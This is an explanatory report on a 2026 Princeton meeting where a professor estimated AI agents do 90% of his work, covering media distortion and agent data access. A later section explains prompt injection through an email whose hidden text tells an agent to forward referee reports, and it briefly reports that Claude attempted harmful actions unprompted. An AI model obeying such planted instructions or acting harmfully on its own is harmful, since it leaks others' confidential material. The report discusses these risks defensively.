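# The Institute for Advanced Study meeting on AI agents, and the claim that they can do 90% of a scientist's intellectual work (early 2026)

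## The meeting in Princeton and how it became public

In the last week of January 2026, a senior astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) in Princeton, New Jersey, led a closed meeting about how artificial intelligence is affecting science. According to David Kipping, a Columbia University astronomer who sat in on it, the professor estimated that AI could now do about 90% of his intellectual work, and nobody present disputed that AI was far better than people at writing software. Kipping described the meeting on his podcast a few days later, and almost all public knowledge of it comes from him, directly or at second hand. He did not name the speaker, whom this report calls "the lead professor".

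The Institute is a private centre for theoretical research, founded in 1930 by the philanthropists Louis Bamberger and his sister, Caroline Bamberger Fuld. It is independent of Princeton University, charges no tuition and relies on gifts and grants. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Faculty and Members 2025–2026* (2025) reports that about 250 researchers from more than 100 institutions come each year to work alongside a permanent faculty, and that their research need not have an immediate application. Early scholars included Albert Einstein, the logician Kurt Gödel and John von Neumann, who led the building of an early programmable computer there. Some of the Institute's present researchers use computer simulations to study the origin and fate of the universe, and they routinely write software as part of their work.

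Kipping was a guest. Big Think's short profile, *David Kipping*, describes an associate professor who founded Columbia's Cool Worlds Laboratory and who looks for planets around other stars, and their moons, by applying statistical methods to data from NASA's Kepler and TESS missions. He also runs a large YouTube channel called Cool Worlds, and the podcast developed alongside it. *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten*, on the programmers' site DEV Community, is the fullest written version of his story. It recounts that he had used neural networks in his own research on planets. About eight years earlier, he had stopped building such models himself because the literature was moving faster than he could follow, and had decided to treat AI as an instrument.

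### What an AI agent does

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, code and calculations in answer to instructions. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the most familiar way to use one. An AI agent is an LLM connected to tools, such as files, email or a terminal (the window in which a user types commands to a computer), so that it can carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. In slides for an invited talk to astronomers, Ciuca (2026) defined an agent as an LLM with actions that works in a loop of planning, acting, observing and revising. The tools Ciuca listed include literature search, running code, astronomical catalogues and telescopes.

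Suppose an astronomer has a file of brightness measurements for one star and wants to know whether a planet passes in front of it. She types the request in a sentence or two. The agent opens the file to see its layout, writes a program that looks for dips in brightness at regular intervals, and runs it. The program crashes because some measurements are missing. The agent reads the error message, changes the program to skip the gaps, and runs it again. This time it finds a dip every few days, draws a graph and reports the result. An LLM without tools would have given her the first version of the program, and she would have had to run it and deal with the crash herself.

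Two products come up repeatedly in accounts of the meeting. Claude is a family of LLMs made by the AI company Anthropic. People also use it as an agent that runs code and edits files, most often through a program called Claude Code. Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI that shows its changes line by line for the user's approval. *Coding With Agents* (Cheung, 2026) dates coding agents to 2025 and AI autocomplete, which suggests the next line for the programmer to accept or reject, to 2021. It puts Claude Code in the newer group and Cursor's line completion in the older one. By that dating, the tools that so impressed the lead professor had been in use for about a year.

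By then many physicists were talking about them. Less than two weeks after Kipping's episode, Trotta, an astrophysicist at the research institute SISSA in Trieste and at Imperial College London, published *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia* (2026), an essay that argues for restraint. Trotta was not at the meeting but agrees with those who were about the speed of LLMs, describing how they follow a user's instructions and write, test and refine complex code faster than any human can.

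### The talk, the meeting and the episode

A visit schedule headed *Speaker* (2026) lists Kipping as giving the astrophysics colloquium at 11 a.m. on Tuesday 27 January 2026. Lunch followed at 12:30, then conversations with individual researchers and tea with the graduate students, until late afternoon. The calendar of the Institute for Advanced Study (2026) also lists that day's lunch, which usually follows the colloquium, in the Lewis Library at Princeton University. Both entries are independent of Kipping's podcast and confirm that he was in Princeton that week.

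*The Forbidden Fruit* places the closed meeting on the day after the colloquium. The date, Wednesday 28 January, is therefore an inference from two sources. Kipping's own description of the episode is less specific, saying that he had spent "this week" visiting the Institute. The schedule, the Institute's calendar and the podcast's feed all point to 2026, so the 2025 date in the last line of *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* is a mistake.

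The episode came out on Sunday 1 February 2026, according to the feed of the Cool Worlds Podcast. Some accounts give 2 February, but the feed is the publisher's own record and therefore more reliable. The difference may simply be due to time zones, if the episode came out late on Sunday in New York, when it was already Monday in Europe. Most episodes are interviews, and the previous one, released on 28 January, was with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, but Kipping spoke alone in this one. He wrote in the description that one meeting "shook me so much I felt compelled to make this special episode". If the meeting took place on the Wednesday, he published his account four days later.

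*The Forbidden Fruit* gives the most detailed account of the meeting, and the details below depend on its accuracy. The lead professor called the meeting to discuss the effect of AI on science, and about thirty people attended. It consisted of a forty-minute presentation, with comments from a historian who had joined by video, and then open discussion. The historian said that this was a historic moment and that somebody should document it. People laughed, but Kipping did not. No cameras or press were present, and Kipping seems to have come across the meeting more or less by chance while visiting the Institute.

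The audience included people who helped create Enzo, Illustris and Gadget, large simulation efforts well known to cosmologists. In these simulations, a computer starts from the conditions of the early universe and calculates, step by step, how gravity and gas physics gather matter into galaxies. The programs take years to write, and mistakes in them can be hard to spot because nobody knows in advance exactly what the right answer is. People who have built them are well placed to judge whether a machine writes good code. Their presence is the main reason the audience's reported agreement on software carries more weight than the enthusiasm of thirty academics chosen at random.

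In the same passage, *The Forbidden Fruit* describes Enzo, Gadget and Illustris as adaptive-mesh codes, programs that divide space into cells and use finer cells where more is happening. That is true of Enzo, but Gadget represents matter as particles, and Illustris is a set of simulations run with a different code, AREPO. Kipping may have been simplifying for a general audience, or someone may have introduced the error when turning his speech into prose. The error doesn't affect the story, but it suggests that other details in the account may also be imprecise.

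### One witness

Kipping's episode is public, but no recording or transcript of the meeting has appeared, and he is the only named source for the lead professor's claims. He was recalling the meeting from memory, without a guest who might have questioned his account. An attendee can easily remember the main point of a speech correctly but forget its qualifications. Kipping did speak publicly within days of the meeting, and any of the thirty or so people he was describing, who work in or near his field, could have contradicted him. That makes it unlikely that he invented the meeting, but it gives less assurance that he didn't exaggerate what was said.

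*The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* treats the meeting's privacy, with no cameras present, as a guarantee that people said what they really thought. That is plausible, but people who expect no record also exaggerate and leave out the caveats they would put in print. Even a sincere estimate offered to colleagues in discussion is not a measurement.

*The Forbidden Fruit* needs more caution than the episode because its account passed through Kipping's memory and then through a writer with a taste for drama. It puts several striking remarks in quotation marks, and some have since been repeated out of context, but they are best read as paraphrase. The piece also mixes reports of what the lead professor said with lunch conversation and Kipping's own worries about his field, which do not carry the same weight. A whole section covers matters that, by the writer's own account, nobody raised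 at the meeting. The order of events is also inconsistent, since the historian comments on a presentation in one paragraph and speaks first in another.

Kipping has told the story at least once more, in an interview with Mayim Bialik and Jonathan Cohen for their podcast. In *Part Two* (2026), released on 8 April, they asked him what AI was doing to science. He recalled going to Princeton and hearing reputable developers of astrophysics simulations praise AI coding tools highly and say the tools coded better than they did. The two accounts, given two months apart, agree on the place, the kind of people there and their opinion of AI's coding ability. His brief answer didn't mention the lead professor or the percentage, so it doesn't further support the 90% figure.

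In the same interview, Kipping says that what he heard at the meeting surprised him, so he tried Claude Code himself. He came away thinking of it more as a much faster programmer than as a better one. A job that might have taken him two days took the agent an hour or two, plus perhaps another hour for finding and fixing its mistakes. He is a better witness than someone who simply adopted the room's opinion, because he was impressed but reached a more measured view by trying the tool himself.

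The interview and the written retelling differ on how much Kipping had used AI. In *Part Two* he says that until about a month earlier he had hardly used it, apart from having ChatGPT proofread and reword some text. According to *The Forbidden Fruit*, he said in the February episode that he used AI to debug code, search the literature, work out derivatives and check video scripts. He may have been playing down those uses compared with what Claude Code had since done for him, or the list may have grown in the retelling. Either way, it is unwise to rely heavily on any single detail that appears only in the retelling.

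The only outside confirmation comes from *The Last Astronomers* (Sokol, 2026), a feature about astrophysicists and AI published in the journal *Science* on 4 June 2026. It reported that major institutions had "rushed to hold meetings" on LLMs and AI agents, and gave the Institute for Advanced Study and the Space Telescope Science Institute in Baltimore as examples. Sokol is a journalist who did his own reporting, at Harvard and elsewhere, so the feature supports the claim that the Institute was holding such meetings in the first half of 2026. The sentence does not include a date, a speaker or anything that was said. It may refer to the gathering that Kipping attended, to a later one, or to several.

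Sokol's feature also helps to explain why the record is so thin. Comparisons between AI tools and human researchers had been "an underground whisper" in the field before they became common talk, and some institutions still preferred to discuss them privately. When Sokol asked to visit the Flatiron Institute, a privately funded research centre, to hear such discussions, its communications team refused after weeks of emails. The team said on background that the internal politics of AI had become too fraught. Kipping's episode stands out partly because he was a visitor who could reach his own audience without going through a press office.

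No public statement about the meeting has come to light from the Institute, the lead professor or anyone else who was there. The Institute for Advanced Study generally issues statements only on matters directly related to its founding values, a policy it adopted to protect its scholars' freedom to hold and express their own views. It would therefore probably have said nothing whether Kipping's account was exact, exaggerated or wrong.

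## What was claimed, and what the coverage made of it

Two claims from the meeting spread widely, and people soon confused them. The coding claim is that AI writes software about ten times better than humans do. The 90% claim is the lead professor's estimate that AI agents can do 90% of his own intellectual work. The simulation builders in his audience could judge the coding claim for themselves, but not the 90% claim, because only he knew what his work consisted of.

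### Ten times better at what?

*The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* attributes to the professor a claim of complete supremacy. A report by Decrypt, a news site that mainly covers cryptocurrency, also uses the word "supremacy", in the phrase "complete coding supremacy over humans". The crypto exchange MEXC reposted that report. Kipping therefore probably used the word in his episode, though it may have been his own summary of what the professor said.

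Programming ability has no single scale, so by ten times better the professor could have meant that AI finishes a program in a tenth of the time, makes a tenth of the mistakes, or handles problems that a human programmer would not attempt. An agent that writes a thousand lines in a minute may still leave more errors than a careful person who takes a week.

The available anecdotes are about time. Claude Code cut Kipping's two-day job to two or three hours, including about an hour of repairs. With eight-hour days, that is roughly five to eight times faster. Trotta quotes a colleague who claimed to do in a day what used to take three months, which would be about sixty times faster. The colleague said this over a drink after a conference in the summer of 2025, so the figure is rough. Both anecdotes support a claim about speed of roughly the size the professor gave, but not a claim that the code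 is ten times more reliable, and Kipping's hour of repairs is some evidence against that.

### The estimate and the integral

According to *The Forbidden Fruit*, the professor immediately hedged his 90% figure, saying it might be 60% or 99%. He included analytical reasoning, mathematics and problem-solving as well as code. At 60%, a person would still have to do 40% of the work, compared with 1% at 99%. A fair paraphrase would be "most of my work, though I can't say how much". He was also estimating what AI *can* do, and a scientist may still do a task he believes an agent could handle, because he enjoys it or because explaining it would take too long.

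The only specific mathematical example in the retelling comes from Kipping. He had tried to solve an integral in Mathematica, a long-established program for algebra and calculus, but the program failed. ChatGPT 5.2 found an answer and set out the chain of substitutions that led to it. A numerical check confirmed the result.

An integral adds up a quantity that changes continuously, such as the light a telescope receives while a planet crosses its star. Finding an exact formula for one can take ingenuity, but testing a formula is easy. Suppose a model proposes that the area under the curve x², from 0 to some number a, is a³/3. For a = 2, the formula gives about 2.667. A computer can cut the same area into thousands of thin strips, add them up and also get about 2.667. A wrong formula is very unlikely to match the computer's result for several more values of a. The test works even if the model's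 explanation of its steps makes no sense.

This makes the integral a good example of useful mathematical work by an LLM, since Kipping did not have to take the answer on trust. But it is only one integral, and *The Forbidden Fruit* does not give the expression, so nobody else can repeat the comparison. Mathematica sometimes fails on an integral because the user has not specified, for example, that a variable is positive. Kipping had also decided that he needed this integral and knew what to do with the answer, and the example does not show how much of his work that represented.

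### Three meanings of "90% of the work"

The professor's 90% figure could be a share of his hours, of the kinds of task he does, or of the value he produces. He does not say which he meant in either account of the meeting, and the three readings have very different consequences.

If the 90% refers to hours, a project that needs 100 hours of a scientist's time would need only 10 after AI takes over the rest, and the scientist could finish ten such projects in the time one used to take. If AI took over 60 of the 100 hours, research would run 2.5 times faster, and if it took over 99, research would run 100 times faster. These are upper limits, because they assume the scientist spends no time writing instructions, waiting for the agent or checking its work.

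Suppose that checking takes up a fifth of the time AI saves. If AI takes over 90 of every 100 hours of work, the scientist spends 18 hours checking and 10 hours on the work AI could not take over. That makes 28 hours in total, so the speed-up falls from 10 times to about 3.6 times. In general, the speed-up is 1 / (1 − p + cp), where p is the share of hours that AI takes over and c is the share of the saved time spent on checking.

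| Share of hours AI takes over | No checking | Checking takes a tenth of the time saved | Checking takes a fifth | Checking takes half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 times faster | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

If nobody checks the AI's work, raising its share from 90% to 99% makes research ten times faster again. If checking takes a fifth of the time saved, the same increase only raises the speedup from 3.6 times to 4.8 times, and no AI could raise it above 5. How much faster science will go therefore depends more on how long the professor spends checking than on whether his true figure was 90% or 99%.

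That time varies with the job. Kipping's hour of repairs on a sixteen-hour programming task comes to about 6%. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. All three researchers work for OpenAI or are paid by it. The study counted follow-up messages rather than hours, so it misses checks done outside the chat, such as working through a derivation on paper. Still, the pattern suggests that difficult science, which the Institute exists to do, needs more checking than routine work.

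On the second reading, the professor was counting kinds of task. Suppose his job has ten: reading papers, writing code, deriving equations, running simulations, making graphs, drafting papers, writing proposals, reviewing other people's work, advising students and choosing the next problem. An AI that handled nine of them would do 90% of his work in this sense. But if advising students took half his week and he still did it himself, his output could at most double. Liao and colleagues raise the same concern about science as a whole, where gains in some tasks may achieve little if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. They also found that even in late 2026, reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's ChatGPT messages.

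The value of the work is harder to divide between scientist and AI. Sokol describes how Alyssa Goodman, an astronomer at the Center for Astrophysics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, wanted to isolate the motion of a distant galaxy's spiral arms from other motions in her data. Her group had failed to do this for years. ChatGPT did it in a few minutes, and the group planned several papers on the resulting map. The AI's contribution took little time, but the papers depended on it as much as on Goodman, who had the data and the question. There is therefore no natural way to assign 90% of their value to either.

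The 90% claim is easiest to believe if it counts kinds of tasks, because an AI then only has to do some useful part of most of them. It would be a much stronger claim about hours worked, but a range of 60 to 99% does not sound like it came from measuring anyone's time. The claim is best understood as an experienced user's impression that AI could now help with, or take over, most of what he does.

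### What silence in a room can show

*The Forbidden Fruit* stresses that not one person disagreed with the coding claim. That is some evidence for the claim, given who was there and that they could object in an open discussion. But some may have kept quiet because they agreed that AI is very good and saw no point in arguing over a factor of ten, or because they had barely used the tools. The speaker was also senior, and by the same account had called the meeting to encourage faster adoption, which may have kept sceptics away.

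The audience did reveal its position on one question. When the professor described how much control he had given AI agents over his digital life, about a third indicated that they had done the same. The rest either had not or did not want to say so.

Silence is much weaker evidence for the 90% claim, because nobody else in the room could check one man's estimate of his own work. *The Forbidden Fruit* follows the figure with the line "The witnesses nodded", but they could have nodded because they believed him or wanted him to continue as easily as because the figure was also true of their own work. To learn whether the thirty agreed, someone would have had to ask each of them to estimate their own figure, preferably in writing and before hearing his.

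Sokol's reporting from the Center for Astrophysics shows how easily one person's account can overstate agreement. Rodrigo Córdova Rosado, a postdoctoral researcher there, told him that "we all collectively came to the realization" that the tools were about to take over. But Cecilia Garraffo, who leads the centre's AI group, thought that AI had not yet surpassed humans, and a graduate student there doubted that it could so easily replace students.

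He also found that Rafael Martínez-Galarza, the AI group's deputy director, had kept quiet about a point in AI's favour. Martínez-Galarza had been one of the most sceptical voices in a group discussion, but the next day, in his own office, he admitted that he could turn much of what he discusses with students into a prompt and get results much faster. He had not wanted to say so in front of students. So there is no reason to assume that everyone who stays quiet at such meetings secretly doubts AI.

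### How one man's estimate became "modern research"

Within days of the episode's release, a clip from it was circulating on X. It had passed 675,000 views when Decrypt wrote its report that week. MEXC's copy of the report is dated 6 February. Decrypt's version gave readers a stronger claim than the one in *The Forbidden Fruit*.

According to the text on MEXC, "the scientists acknowledged" that AI agents "now perform up to 90% of the intellectual labor behind modern research". This attributes one professor's claim about his own work to a group of scientists and extends it to modern research in general. It also changes "can do" to "now perform" and drops his hedge, since "up to 90%" makes 90 the maximum and he had allowed for 99. The word "acknowledged" presents the claim as a fact, although the professor was guessing.

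Decrypt attributed the coding claim to the lead presenter and made clear that the story came from Kipping. It may also have followed his spoken words closely where *The Forbidden Fruit* did not. But one of its quotations probably misled readers, whatever he said about the number. Directly after the sentence about 90%, Decrypt quotes Kipping saying that this wasn't just the voices in his own head and that "everybody was saying the same thing". A reader would naturally conclude that everybody was saying 90%. The corresponding passage in *The Forbidden Fruit* is about his shock at hearing other people voice anxieties he had thought were only his.

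*AI Takes Over Research Tasks, Scientists Voice New Fears*, an undated piece by Aaron S. for the crypto-education site BitDegree, drops the 90% figure altogether. It reports Kipping as explaining that AI "completes much of the work they once carried out themselves", and adds that the group agreed this shift was widespread. "Much of the work" is a safer phrase than 90%, but the piece still presents a possibility as an established practice, and it turns the group's agreement into a claim about scientists who were not in the room. To its credit, it includes the attendees' fears about losing their skills, which the 90% sentence leaves out.

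Something similar happened to Sokol's own feature in June. He wrote that many scientists fear AI could cause the death of astrophysics "as a human endeavor" if researchers let it into every stage of their work. Udinmwen (2026) covered the same fears for the technology site TechRadar, in *AI tools could lead to nothing less than the death of astrophysics*. The headline omits both the condition and the words "as a human endeavor", which turns a fear about people losing their place in astrophysics into a warning that the field itself could die.

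### Responses to the episode

The named scientist most likely to have responded directly is Sabine Hossenfelder, a theoretical physicist with a large YouTube following, in a video. Summify's machine-written summary of it, *AI is changing the World Of Theoretical Physics, Fast*, mentions a room of astrophysicists who accepted that AI was now competitive with humans in analytic reasoning and mathematics. The summary does not name Kipping or the Institute, but Summify's separate entry for Kipping lists him as mentioned in one video, about AI's effect on physics, so Hossenfelder's video is probably connected to the meeting.

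If this was the same meeting, Hossenfelder took it as one of several signs that theorists will increasingly interpret results that machines produce. She also predicted a flood of mediocre papers within one or two years, and hoped that the pressure would eventually raise standards. "Competitive with humans" is a more modest claim than 90% of a scientist's work, but it again attributes one speaker's view to everyone in the room. The summary is a poor guide to her exact words, since it calls her "he" and has a stray Russian word in an English sentence.

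Other essays from that February had earlier origins, though they are easy to mistake for replies to Kipping. Trotta's never mentions him or the meeting, and it opens with the conversation from the previous summer. David Hogg, an astrophysicist at New York University, posted *Why do we do astrophysics?* that month. Sokol traces the paper to a talk in September 2025, at which a visiting speaker told an audience of mostly graduate students that science no longer needed graduate students. Both men had taken up the subject before Kipping went to Princeton, which suggests that the debate was already under way rather than started by his episode.

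In his April interview with Bialik and Cohen, two months after Decrypt's report, Kipping neither defended the 90% figure nor objected to how others had interpreted it.

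## The case for full adoption: giving an agent email, files and computer access

According to *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten*, the lead professor had already given AI agents control of his email, files, servers and calendar. He mainly used Claude and Cursor, with GPT as a backup. The piece compares the agents' access to root access, the unrestricted control that an administrator has over a Unix computer. The comparison may be figurative, since an agent can read someone's email and run programs from his account without administrator rights. A third of the room said they had also given agents access, but nobody recorded whether they had connected one calendar or everything the professor had.

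### From frustration to trust

The professor did not trust the tools at first. He spent a long time on trial and error, including hours of typing at the models in capital letters. According to the same account, most people give up after one poor result, while those who persist gain a large advantage.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, offers some evidence for this. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. An expert's instruction also led to about twelve actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice's. But "expert" here means someone who knows the task well, as judged by a model reading the transcript, whether or not they had practice with the tool. The study therefore suggests that an astrophysicist who can recognise a wrong answer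 has good reason to persist, though it doesn't show that persistence helps everyone.

He began with Cursor because it displayed changes line by line, in what programmers call a diff. If the agent shortens the time step in a simulation, the old value appears in red and the new one in green. As he came to trust the results, he found the diffs a nuisance and moved to Claude. Claude split a job among several sub-agents that worked in parallel, and it did not show him every change.

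A careful person might do this when mistakes are rare enough that checking takes more time than it saves. Suppose it takes two minutes to check a change, and a missed mistake takes half an hour to fix later. Checking then saves time overall only if more than one change in fifteen contains a mistake. If one in five does, two minutes of checking avoids an average of six minutes of later work per change. If one in fifty does, it avoids only 36 seconds.

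The calculation assumes that a missed mistake never wastes more than half an hour. That is reasonable for a program that draws graphs, but not for a deleted data set or an email sent to the wrong person. And once the professor stops reading the changes, he is less able to tell how often the agent gets them wrong.

Other users have also given agents more freedom. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, a share that passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users. They approve less in advance but step in more when something goes wrong. If the professor did the same, he gave up less supervision than the story suggests.

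Approving every step may also protect people less than they think. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding project, and a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the agent's ordinary requests for permission. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more requests.

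Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and a professor with years of simulation data on the same disk would presumably read more carefully. But the stakes stayed the same throughout, so they don't explain why the testers got worse over time. More likely, people stop reading a question after they have answered it fifty times.

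The lead professor didn't have this automatic check in January, because Anthropic didn't introduce it until March 2026. Before then, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent asked by default before every file change and command, so users couldn't start a large task and walk away unless they bypassed the permission checks.

The professor would solve a problem in Cursor, check the answer in Claude and then discuss it with GPT. Cursor lets users choose models from several companies, including Anthropic, so he may sometimes have used Claude to check an answer that Claude had produced. Even three different models might share a mistake. The method also tests only the answer to a problem, so he could not use it to find out whether the agent had opened the wrong file or written to the wrong person.

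### What the access makes possible

Suppose an astrophysicist and a colleague in another country are simulating how galaxies form. The colleague emails her a corrected table of gas cooling rates, and she asks her agent to rerun the simulation with the new table and compare the result with their telescope data.

The agent finds the email and saves the table. It finds the settings file in her project folder that uses the old table and changes it to use the new one. It logs in to the university's computing cluster with her account and starts the job at six in the evening. At eleven, the job stops because the disk is full. The agent reads the error message, moves some old output to an archive and restarts the job. By morning, it has compared the simulated galaxies with the telescope data, drawn a graph, drafted a reply to the colleague and found a time when she is free to talk.

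With a chatbot, she would have had to do each step herself, and she wouldn't have found the stopped job until nine the next morning, ten hours after it failed. The agent saves time mostly because it can act while she is asleep.

This is also the best argument for broad access. She didn't know the disk would fill up, so she would not have thought to give the agent permission to move old output. An agent with access only to the email and the settings file would have stopped at eleven too. Research is full of small, unforeseen obstacles, and an agent without permission to fix one may have to wait for a human.

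The time that broad access saves in practice is harder to estimate. Anthropic reports that teams using its automatic check submit about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes proposed for a project. But the most productive teams may have been the first to turn it on, and the figure reflects fewer interruptions in programming, so it doesn't measure the effect of access to email. Still, it is a reminder that removing approvals need not make anyone ten times faster.

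### Whose information is it?

A senior scientist's inbox contains a lot that other people sent in confidence. It may hold papers he is reviewing for journals, his referee reports on them, letters about students' grades or health, and collaborators' unpublished data. Astronomers already give some of this to AI deliberately. Sokol found that many were using agents for a first read of their peers' submitted proposals. The lead professor reportedly used AI to help screen graduate applicants and called the results the best of his career. The Institute does not award degrees, so these may have been applicants for research posts, but either way they had sent their files for a selection committee to read.

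Claude Code runs on the user's own computer and sends Anthropic the prompts, including the contents of any file the agent opens, but not the whole folder it can access. The user may not know which files the agent opened. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the program also keeps a plain-text transcript of each session on the user's computer, for 30 days by default, so a referee report could remain there after the user deletes the original.

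How long Anthropic keeps Claude Code data, and whether it trains on it, depends on the type of account:

| Account | Does Anthropic train on the data? | How long does it normally keep the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal plan, training allowed | Yes | 5 years |
| Personal plan, training refused | No | 30 days |
| Team, enterprise or programming-interface account | Only if the customer opts in | 30 days |
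| Enterprise account with zero retention | Only if the customer opts in | Not kept, with exceptions for the strongest models |

These periods have exceptions. On personal plans, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* allows the company to keep a session for up to two years if its automated systems flag a breach of its usage policy. A user who later opts out of training also can't remove their data from models Anthropic has already trained.

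Anthropic has stricter retention rules for its strongest models. Since 9 June 2026, its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30-day retention even for organisations that had arranged zero retention. The company's reason is that some attacks only become visible across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored data, but a small group of approved reviewers can if, for example, automated systems flag it. In November, the company let enterprise customers keep the data on their own servers, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Personal plans have no zero-retention option, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, and an organisation's zero-retention arrangement does not cover data that other companies' connected tools process.

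The lead professor paid hundreds of dollars a month for his subscriptions himself, which suggests they were personal plans. If so, he had the weakest protection in the table unless he had opted out of having his data used for training. A scientist whose university buys Claude for Education is better protected, because Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* excludes that product from the consumer training terms.

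Cursor promises not to train its models on users' code and prompts if they turn on a setting called Privacy Mode, according to the terms quoted in ConductAtlas' *Cursor data use privacy overview*, captured in September 2026. Otherwise, it may store the code and prompts and train on them. Requests pass through Cursor's servers even if users have their own accounts with a model provider, according to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. When the professor checked one problem in Cursor, Claude and GPT, it therefore went to at least three companies, each with its own terms.

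### When an email gives the orders

Even perfect privacy terms can't prevent every leak, because someone other than the provider may trick the agent. An LLM receives both its user's request and the documents it reads as text, so it can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction from its user. Attackers exploit this by planting instructions in what the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* warns that these instructions may be hidden in an email or web page, where a human reader would not see them.

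Suppose the professor asks his agent to summarise the day's email. One message looks like a conference invitation but contains hidden instructions to forward his latest referee reports to an outside address. If the agent obeys, it sends the reports using permissions he gave it, without anyone breaking into his account or stealing his password.

Email is especially risky to connect because strangers can put text in front of the agent, the inbox contains private information, and the agent can send that information out. Such an attack needs all three conditions, and a folder of the professor's own simulation data, with no connection to the internet, meets only the second.

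Defences had improved by the summer of 2026. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic reported that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested with an automatic check on. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using a comparable check in its Codex agent, let through 5.83% of attempts. At that rate, an attacker making twelve independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

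Zero in 720 is a strong result, but it doesn't show that Claude is immune. Ten repeats of one scenario are less informative than ten different scenarios. The testers also designed their attacks against an older Claude model, but a determined attacker would design them against the model the victim uses. The professor had made his decision at least six months earlier, with older models and without this check.

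Agents can also attempt harmful actions when no attacker is involved. In August 2026, Anthropic described cases among its own staff in which Claude had done so without being asked.

### Does the advantage outweigh the loss of privacy?

Someone at the meeting asked the lead professor about privacy and whether he had at least read the terms of service. He reportedly said he didn't care, because the advantage was so large that the loss of privacy was "irrelevant". He gave much the same answer to concerns about jobs, energy use, the climate and the power of billionaires.

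This position is reasonable when the information is his own, because he is the best judge of how much his privacy matters to him. His email was probably already on a large company's servers. If an agent saves him ten hours a week, he may happily let another company store his drafts and appointments for a month, even if he has no fear of falling behind his rivals.

But the argument doesn't work for information that belongs to other people, because he gets the advantage and they bear the risk. He can ask his collaborators, who might accept the risk because they also benefit from finishing a joint paper sooner. Few applicants would feel able to refuse a request from the person deciding whether to hire them. He can't ask the people whose paper he is reviewing without revealing that he is the reviewer, so he would have to ask the journal.

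A reviewer who promises confidentiality breaks that promise by passing the paper on, even if nobody reads it. He could fairly reply that harm is unlikely, since probably no human at an AI company will ever read a particular referee report and the authors may never be worse off. But he can't judge the risk without knowing the terms. On a personal plan, a single setting decides whether Anthropic keeps the material for 30 days or uses it for training and keeps it for five years.

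His answer also treats the loss of privacy as the only downside. An agent could also damage a collaborator's work by deleting their only copy of a data set, or damage his reputation by sending an email in his name that he would never have written.

### Narrower permissions, and what they cost

The astrophysicist with the cooling table could have kept most of the benefit while giving the agent less access. She could have forwarded it that one email instead of connecting her inbox. She could have given it a separate cluster account that could start jobs and move files in this project but couldn't delete anything or see other projects. The agent could have drafted the reply, and she could have read it before sending it herself.

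This would take her a few minutes before and after the job, plus about an hour once to set up the account. The agent could still rescue the simulation at eleven at night, but it would miss anything useful elsewhere in her inbox, such as an earlier message from the colleague warning about the same table. And if she wanted the agent to sort her email or arrange her meetings, narrow permissions wouldn't work, because those jobs require wider access.

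She could also approve the agent's plan instead of each step. People seem to read plans more carefully, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan would not reveal every later mistake, but she could use the review to tell the agent not to send email or delete old data.

Several universities now require similar limits. The University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Dos and Do Nots* forbids broad or persistent access and allows only what a task needs, for as long as it needs it. The university's *Agentic AI Guidance* tells users to assume that an agent can reach everything their account can, unless a technical limit prevents it, and forbids giving agents student records or protected research data. The University of Missouri System's *Responsible Use of AI Tools* says staff should avoid connecting AI to email, storage or research systems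 without approval, and requires a human to review any action the AI suggests before it happens.

Other rules would have barred the professor from connecting an agent to email. *Agentic AI security*, a guide for the University of Pennsylvania's law school, says that faculty can't for now connect Claude, ChatGPT or any other external agent to the school's email, calendar or file storage. Wharton, the same university's business school, sets conditions instead. Its *Agentic AI Guidelines* require contracts that prevent the AI company from training on university data, and say that agents should not retain student records protected by FERPA, the US law on educational privacy.

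These rules often have little to do with how capable an AI is. Southern Methodist University's *Using AI Tools with University Data* allows Microsoft's Copilot Chat for all three of the university's classes of data, including the most restricted, but Claude only for public data. A scientist there who thinks Claude writes better code still can't give it confidential files. The difference probably reflects the university's agreements with the two companies. If so, a better contract could give scientists more useful access without requiring them to care less about privacy.

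Rules of this kind are still changing. The University of Guelph's *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Guideline* (2026), approved on 23 June, added guidance on agents, hiring and research to an earlier version that had covered only security risks. It also lists permitted and unauthorised uses, and the university expects to update the list as new uses appear. Such a list is more practical than a general warning to be careful, because a scientist with a paper to review can check beforehand whether his agent may open it.

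## The argument from competition

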